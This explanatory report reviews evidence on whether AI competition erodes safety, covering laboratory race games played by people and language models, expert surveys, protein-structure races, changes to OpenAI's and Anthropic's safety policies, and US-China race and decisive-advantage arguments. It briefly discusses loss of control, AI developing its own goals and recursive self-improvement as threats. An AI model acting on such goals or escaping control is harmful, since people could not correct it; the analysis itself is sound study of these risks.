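Researchers have tested whether competition lowers safety outside formal models by putting volunteers, language models and AI experts into simulated races, and by studying scientists who compete to publish first. The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence, but outsiders see only part of it.

### People in a laboratory race

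*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Each person played a company racing another to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately earned them more points. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the players shared if they tied.

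A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. The loser always kept the points from each round.

The table shows what a player could expect from a nine-round race (the average length) if both players stuck to one choice throughout:

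| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the other player does. At 60% and 90%, these two plans form an assurance game. Real players could also change their choices during play, which makes the full game more complicated.

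Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one. They also expected people's general taste for risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how people played. Both predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their taste for risk made no clear difference. The researchers then added the 10% group, which took somewhat more risks than the other two. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test results and regressions agree with this one.)

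After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the other player had just done so. Patterns found this way deserve some caution, because researchers who check enough possible patterns will find a few by chance. The copying effect was strong in the main analysis, but in the analysis they had planned in advance it was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

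The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

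The experiment also had no comparison group of people working alone. Because every participant had a rival, we can learn how people react to what a rival does, but not whether having a rival made anyone less careful. The risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company that caused it.

### Language models in the same race

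Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game and compared them with the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its individual races often differed from people's. When the researchers sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people used all of them, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none. Claude Opus 5 used only two. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs above. For both people and Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last move was the best predictor of the next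 choice. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story used to describe the game. With the same rules and payoffs, it never chose Unsafe under some stories and chose it about a third of the time under others.

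Changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very risk-loving had an even larger effect, raising the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's score in this game therefore depends at least as much on its prompt as on its rival. Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in races of three, 27% in races of four and 22% in races of five, though the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

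These results are weak evidence of how companies behave, since people still run companies. The results would matter much more if companies left decisions about speed and testing to AI agents.

### What experts do in games, and what they fear

*Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game, first developed in 2018, in which participants play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what the game's three senior facilitators learned from running it for four years. They repeatedly saw races destabilize the simulated world, and saw players reach international agreements that were hard to keep.

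This is weak evidence about competition. The designers built the game around a race, so we would expect players to race. The lessons are based on the impressions of three people who know the game well and want it to teach something, and no comparison group played a version without a race. Such games are more useful for suggesting what could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of a much larger group of experts, who answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revised their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds about 24 risks from AI, each rating the severity of the risks within their expertise. They rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous capabilities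 and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at about 7% with practical, cost-effective precautions. That was one of the largest drops for any risk. But when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five chosen most often.

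For the 16.6% figure, a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. The experts' definition of the risk already included the claim that racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. They were therefore judging how bad that would be, and were not asked whether competition has this effect.

### Biologists in a hurry

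The best evidence that competition itself lowers quality comes from outside AI. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied these races using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality. Economists rarely have such a direct measure of how carefully people work.

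Hill and Stein reasoned that another month of work improves a structure but also gives rivals another month to publish first. Suppose the month would make the result 3% more valuable, and being beaten would cost the team half its credit. Waiting is then worth it only if the chance of being beaten that month is below about 6%, so a team facing a 10% chance will publish what it has. Because the most promising projects attract the most competitors, they expected the most important structures to be the most rushed.

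The data fit this prediction. The structures that looked most promising beforehand drew more competition, and teams finished them faster and did poorer work on them. If important proteins are harder to study, that could explain the poorer work but not the faster completion. Hill and Stein also found that the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, although difficulty alone should have affected those scientists just as much. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures added since the archive opened in 1971 would cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

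In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, an earlier paper on the same field, Hill and Stein (2023) found that the winners of these races got more of the attention but not all of it, and that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If scientists rush when coming second hurts them this little, AI companies that expect the winner to dominate a market might rush even more.

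Solving protein structures differs from building AI in important ways, though. Other scientists can redo a poor protein structure, and the mistake rarely hurts anyone. A company that releases a dangerous model could face lawsuits, lose customers or harm its own staff, so it has reasons to be careful that a biologist doesn't have. The study shows that skilled professionals cut corners to be first, but we can't infer from it which ones an AI company would cut.

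### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper this, and also described less thorough tests and less time to fix problems. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with the six months testers had for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester told the Financial Times that growing capabilities were a reason for more caution.

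OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and was using automated tests and testing nearly finished versions of its models. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it was now improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up, while experts continued to do deeper checks.

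OpenAI's explanation could account for much of the change. A small update to a model it has already studied needs less testing than an entirely new model, and computers can run tests in hours that once took people weeks. But faster tests don't replace slow ones if the danger takes time to find, and checking a nearly finished model can miss problems that appear in the final version. The explanation also doesn't cover why OpenAI wanted to release models so often, and competition is one likely reason.

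Developers' safety reports have sometimes come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first safety report on the model several weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. The next day, in the post on its new framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". Each company decided for itself when the rule on reporting applied, and neither broke a clear rule by its own reading.

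### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written their competitors into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the document that sets its safety requirements for powerful models, has a section on what happens if another developer releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and meets three conditions:

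1. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. Its reasoning is sound for some dangers. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 people from using its model to make a weapon. If an equally capable model without safeguards is available, most of them can use that one instead, so OpenAI's safeguards no longer achieve much.

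The same reasoning fails if the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose two companies each have a 5% chance of losing control of their AI. The chance that at least one of them does is just under 10%. If one relaxes its safeguards and doubles its own risk, the combined chance rises to 14.5%. Relaxing safeguards adds to the combined risk even if the other company has been careless. OpenAI's first condition, applied strictly, would rule out that change, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

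The third condition limits how far safeguards can fall, since OpenAI must keep its own above its rival's. But the least careful developer with a comparable model then sets that limit. The clause is only a permission, so it shows that OpenAI wanted the freedom to respond to its rivals, not that it has done so. OpenAI may soon change the clause, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework.

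According to the same report, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. The formal models lack measurements of this kind. A rival that did without such monitoring could use the computing power it saved to build better AI models or serve more customers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied stricter safeguards to each new level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A February 2026 revision separates the steps Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic no longer promises to take the latter alone.

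Competition was an important reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

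But when Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also gave reasons that have little to do with competition. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

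In the July policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing and keeping up with careless rivals. The company therefore changed its promise because of pressure it expected, rather than breaking it under pressure. Even so, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now saw safety promises from any lab as worthless.

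An appendix to the policy replaces the old promise and describes how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. The first two commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
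| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

The first commitment resembles the behavior of the leader in Armstrong's model, which takes precautions only while it is well ahead. The second is what a player in an assurance game would promise. The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it does not commit to it.

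Competition has also spread some safety practices. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own in 2023. It also says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. By its account, the cost was reasonable, and some other companies have since built similar filters. This is the "race to the top" that Amodei hoped for, at least for measures that companies could afford.

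### Models that companies held back

Companies sometimes withhold or delay a release. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking, and instead gave it to selected organizations to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

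OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the company's rules required stronger safeguards for it. A version of Astra was on the market by late October.

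The timing of the framework's revision has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Still, rewriting a company's strictest rules just as they begin to apply is uncomfortable, especially with rivals close behind. Comparing the old and new safeguards would show whether OpenAI strengthened them or made them easier to meet.

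Both cases show that competition doesn't always override caution. But the delays lasted only weeks or months, and both concerned hacking, where a company could expect quick, obvious harm that people would trace to its model. Anthropic may also have found it unusually easy to wait, since Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. A company would find it harder to wait if its rival were a few weeks behind, or if the danger were harder to demonstrate.

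### Other explanations

Most of this evidence suggests that competition lowers safety. Volunteers copied a rival's unsafe choices, biologists did poorer work when they faced more competition, and two leading AI companies have made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do. But some of the agreement comes from a small group of researchers. Han worked on both the human and the language-model experiments, wrote several of the formal models and is a coauthor of the Delphi study. Alexander Saeri, who led that study, also coauthored the paper on *Intelligence Rising*. Hill and Stein's work is independent of theirs, and it is the only research here that compares people under more and less competitive pressure.

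No such comparison exists for the AI companies, and explanations other than competition fit much of what they did. A company with no rivals would still want to start earning money from an expensive model as soon as possible. Automated tools have made some tests faster. Anthropic would have had trouble with unclear test results even if it had been a monopoly. A company may also relax a rule because it has learned that the danger is smaller than it feared, although that is hard to reconcile with the companies' own warnings in 2026.

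With better records, researchers could tell these explanations apart. If competition is the cause, a company's tests should get shorter after a rival releases a strong model and longer when the company is comfortably ahead. If better tools are the cause, tests should get shorter whatever rivals do, and should find just as many problems. To check this, researchers would need to know when each model's training ended, when each round of tests took place, what problems testers found, and what the company did about them. Evaluators based inside the labs could collect this information.

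They might also be able to measure how large the effect is, which matters a great deal to the argument for racing. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless developer, racing stopped being worthwhile once it added more than two percentage points to the risk of disaster. The experiments and the companies' conduct give good reason to think that competition adds some risk, but they don't show whether it adds one percentage point or ten.

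## Is there a race between states, and would its winner gain a decisive advantage?

The case for trying to win the race assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and that whoever gets there first could overrule everyone else. If China wants something else from AI, the United States may not be in a race. If the winner would get only a temporary edge, there is much less reason to accept the dangers of racing.

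### What China says and does

China's government is ambitious about AI. According to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one. He thinks the US and Chinese governments both expect the country with the most powerful AI to set global standards and lead economically and militarily in the coming decades. But the US mainly wants the most capable models, while China wants AI in use across 90% of its economy by 2030, under close state control.

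China's published plans hardly mention superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." That phrase is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI" and need not mean a machine that matches people at everything. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world without giving any country permanent control of it.

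The Chinese government's conduct fits these documents fairly well:

| What a state racing to superintelligence would probably do | What China has done |
|---|---|
| Gather the best chips in one project | Made no concerted move to centralize computing power |
| Buy every advanced chip it could | Limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to favor Chinese ones |
| Keep its best models secret | Let most labs publish theirs |
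| Spend on the American scale | Invested about a tenth as much in data centers in 2025 |

American technology companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by Kyle Chan, puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Alibaba invested about €15 billion in the year to March, according to BOFIT (2026), a Finnish research institute. BOFIT also cites a Rhodium Group estimate of a tenfold difference in data centers. But China's lower spending is weak evidence about its aims, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy.

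China's limit on chip imports is stronger evidence, because a government that expected the next two years to decide everything would be unlikely to turn away chips its companies needed. Beijing seems to be preparing for a long contest, and MERICS, a German research institute, expects self-reliance in semiconductors to be a major theme of Chinese policy. Even Luong (2026), an analyst at the American commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, argues in *Two Loops* that China relies on openness, publishing its models so that people everywhere will use and improve them, which strengthens Chinese industry.

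Rendall and colleagues conclude that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". A secret project is possible, but it would need a great many chips, which even China's commercial labs lack.

### The contrary reading

People who think China is racing can point to statements by its leaders. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a conversation between a believer and a skeptic. The skeptic says that an earlier Chinese "AI megaproject" spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. The believer answers that in spring 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, stressed the development of AGI.

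Chinese companies may be more interested in AGI than their government is. Chan names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions to the general lack of interest. More recently, Z.AI has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

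Chinese officials' views also seem to be changing, or at least to differ. In September 2026 China dismissed American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister in charge of China's spies, was more worried that AI could turn public opinion against the regime. Yet in November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. An official who believes in an intelligence explosion might want to prevent one, or might want China to have it first.

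Together, these facts are decent evidence that the two governments have been competing for different things, but weaker evidence that they will continue to. A change in the first three rows of the table would be the clearest sign that Beijing had begun to race. If it took over the leading labs' chips, bought as many foreign chips as it could and stopped its best developers from publishing, its official plans would no longer matter much as evidence.

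### Who told Washington there was a race

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces much of the American belief in a race to technology companies. The article in Transformer, which one of the four wrote drawing on the paper, dates the fear to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

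Other companies also invoked competition with China to argue for policies that suited them. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Scale AI and Palantir cited China when they argued for more military spending on AI, and both won large defense contracts. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI."

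A company that profits from warning about a race with China can still be right, since it would say much the same if China were racing. But the companies' testimony is weaker because they draw opposite policy conclusions from that warning. Anthropic argues that beating China requires tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia argues that it requires selling more of them. Each recommends a policy that suits its business or its prior beliefs.

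Profit isn't the only explanation, though. Some people who shaped the Biden administration's chip controls were worried about catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation with the same concern, funded two of the research groups involved. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That claim was easier to defend before Chinese lab leaders began talking about self-training models. It may also become less true because Americans keep repeating the story.

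### Two mistaken races

Governments have misjudged their rivals before. The physicists who urged President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb in 1939 had good reason to fear that Germany would build one first, since chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission and Germany controlled the uranium mines of Czechoslovakia. But in 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept only a modest research program. The Americans kept racing against Germany for more than two years. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved.

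Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos that December because he had joined only to keep Germany from being the only country with the bomb. Almost nobody followed him. The project's leaders now had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan and their distrust of the Soviet Union. Rotblat later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said months earlier that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

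In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the United States had a real rival but badly overestimated its strength. An intelligence estimate from early 1960 projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 long-range missiles ready by the middle of 1961, but it had only four. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and was president by the time satellite photographs discredited it. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had about as many long-range missiles as the United States.

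In both cases, learning the truth did little to stop the buildup. Supporters of racing can fairly reply that intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely. Two famous overestimates don't show how often governments exaggerate a rival's progress, but they do suggest that Washington should decide now what evidence about China would persuade it to slow down, because a large project soon gains supporters who would back it even without the original reason for it.

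### How long the lead is

The gap between American and Chinese models matters for the second claim, that winning the race would be decisive. Other estimates mostly agree with the four to eight months given earlier. In July 2026, Chris McGuire put the gap at six to eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, and VandeHei reported in September that most experts he talked to put it at about half a year. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that puts the best Chinese open-weight models four months behind. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month gap as chip controls and the crackdown on distillation take effect.

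Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% performance gap between US and Chinese AI in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Converting that gap into a lead in months would require knowing how fast scores rise.

A lead of a few months sounds trivial by the standards of past arms races, but it would be worth more if AI greatly sped up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, who think AI could bring a century's worth of progress in a decade. That is 10 times the ordinary pace. The table shows how much ordinary progress a lead would then represent:

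| Pace of progress | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 months | 8 months |
| 10 times faster | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50 times faster | 17 years | 33 years |
| 100 times faster | 33 years | 67 years |

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead was the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. To turn today's lead into one that large, AI would have to make military technology advance 30 to 90 times faster than usual. Even a century of progress in a decade, ten times the usual pace, would fall well short. A smaller gap might still be enough for one crucial weapon, and the leader might pull further ahead if its AI improved itself faster.

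### How much research AI would have to do

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect progress that fast. The effect depends on how much of the research AI can take over. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research would then go twice as fast if AI did half the work, 10 times as fast if it did 90%, and 50 times as fast if it did 98%.

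The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, wait for scarce chips and work out what the results mean. If those tasks take half of a project's time, even instant code can at most double its speed. But once AI does nearly all the work, small increases in its share have large effects. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the pace, and going from 95% to 97.5% doubles it again.

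Rendall and colleagues think early stages of the loop may already be visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. Amodei attributes much of the acceleration in 2026 to AI that helps build its successors. Both observations are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but neither establishes a 10-fold speedup, let alone a 50-fold one. Developers could measure the speedup directly with each new model by giving similar teams the same research goals and number of chips, letting only some teams use AI agents, and comparing how long they take. If the speedup kept growing after the easy tasks were automated, the case for a decisive lead would be much stronger.

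### Copying, factories and armies

The leader also has to prevent its rival from copying its work. McGuire says distillation lets Chinese companies skip some, but not all, of the expensive training process. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 in Thailand on banned American chips, with data taken illicitly from American labs. China Daily, in the headline of *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), accuses the Americans of distilling Chinese models too. In a report that Fudan University describes, Anthropic warned that distillation and gaps in the export controls could cut the American lead to a few months.

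Copying may matter less in the final stage of a race. Distillation works only if the leader lets others use its model, and a developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion could keep its best systems to itself. A rival would then have to steal the model's weights. One theft could suddenly erase most of the lead, although the thief would still need enough chips to run the model. McGuire notes that even Kimi K3, which anyone can download, needs advanced chips that come almost entirely from American companies.

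Even a leader that kept its AI secret would have to turn designs into weapons. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how much each stage of the AI supply chain depends on a few suppliers. The measure sums the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, so it is 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. The use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, roughly the same as a market with nine equal competitors. But advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, because one company does about 90% of it, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000. Gallium, a metal used in electronics, scores close to 9,800, since nearly all of it comes from China.

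A superintelligence could perhaps design substitutes for these inputs, but somebody would have to build the mines, refineries and factories. China has advantages here. According to VandeHei, it is likely to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. It also installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and one Chinese company has over 70% of the global drone market.

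Faster production could cancel a lead in software. Suppose the United States develops an AI that can design a decisive weapon, and needs 24 months to mass-produce it. China develops an equally good AI six months later but needs only 18 months for production, so both countries would have the weapon at the same time. This would not hold if the American AI can run robot factories that build more robot factories, or if the weapon is software that needs no factory, such as a cyberattack that might be ready within days.

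### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon makes the strongest argument against a decisive advantage over China or Russia. The state leading in AI would have to prevent a nuclear-armed rival from striking back, and Fearon expects the rival to find countermeasures that would be hard to beat even with superintelligence. The rival could move its missiles more often, build decoys or make its submarines quieter. Meanwhile, the leading state would still have to put its best ideas through procurement and production.

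Disarming a nuclear power leaves almost no room for error. If a country has 100 hidden missiles and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance against each. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real target, so its leaders would have to trust their AI's calculations with their own cities at stake.

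This calculation is weak because the chances may not be independent. A cyberattack on the command system could stop every missile from launching, however well each one was hidden. An AI might also find a method nobody has imagined. Fearon asks how we can usefully define an intelligence that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

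Fearon's argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons. Most states have none, and an AI leader could overpower them without having to defeat a nuclear deterrent. It might also use economic pressure or subvert a rival's government, which nuclear threats do little to prevent. A lead could therefore give a country great power over most of the world even if China and Russia remained safe from attack. But a nuclear-armed country might become quicker to launch in a crisis merely because it feared losing its deterrent.

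### What four years of nuclear monopoly bought

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, a lead several times longer than today's lead in AI, yet it had little success in getting the Soviet Union to do what it wanted. Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe, and Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June he blockaded West Berlin. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain, but those planes could not carry atomic bombs. It supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade the following May.

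One reason is that a state can be the first to build a weapon without having enough of them. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

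The lead was also shorter than American officials had hoped. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviets, who copied it closely for their first test. Spying probably saved them a year or two. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists of its own, and they already knew the effort would succeed because they had seen that a bomb worked.

The American nuclear monopoly may still have given the United States some advantage. Stalin's forces did not shoot down the planes supplying Berlin, and he never invaded Western Europe, but historians disagree about how much the bomb had to do with either. American leaders also chose not to use their advantage fully, although some people wanted to attack before the Soviets had their own bomb. We therefore know what one government did with a lead, which may be less than it could have done.

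The comparison with AI is imperfect. An AI might design better AI and build factories, so a lead in AI could grow in a way the nuclear lead did not. But China has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, while the Soviet Union then had none. The most useful lesson is probably that a state may need to produce a powerful weapon in quantity before it gains a decisive advantage. The Americans had a weapon that could destroy a city in 1945, but four years later their officers still doubted that they had enough to win a war.

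Several observations could show whether AI would be different. The lead might become decisive if American developers pulled steadily further ahead as AI took over more of their research, but probably not if Chinese developers kept catching up within months. Governments could also measure how long armies take to field a new AI-designed weapon in large numbers once a prototype works. If that continued to take years, a few months' lead in models would be worth little. The nuclear question is harder to settle safely, but naval exercises could test whether AI was making submarines easier to find.

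## Would an agreement to slow down hold?

A lead can look decisive beforehand even if it turns out not to be, so a developer who fears falling behind will slow down only if its rivals do too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and ask what such an agreement would need. They returned to the question two months later in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which firms can slow down without stopping for good.

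### When self-interest is enough

In the later model, Fudenberg and Koh imagine two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. There is no danger until one firm's AI becomes more capable than safety research can handle, and from then on both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Pacing means that both firms advance exactly as fast as safety research.

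Suppose that a firm working at full speed raises its own profits by 10% a month and lowers its rival's by 5%, and that safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow by an extra 2.5% a month. The outcome then depends on the monthly hazard beyond the threshold:

- **Below 2.5%**, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so pacing can't last.
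- **Between 2.5% and 5%**, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **Above 5%**, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. While it leads, its own speed sets the danger for both, and the safety is worth more to it than the 5% growth it gives up. Only pacing survives.

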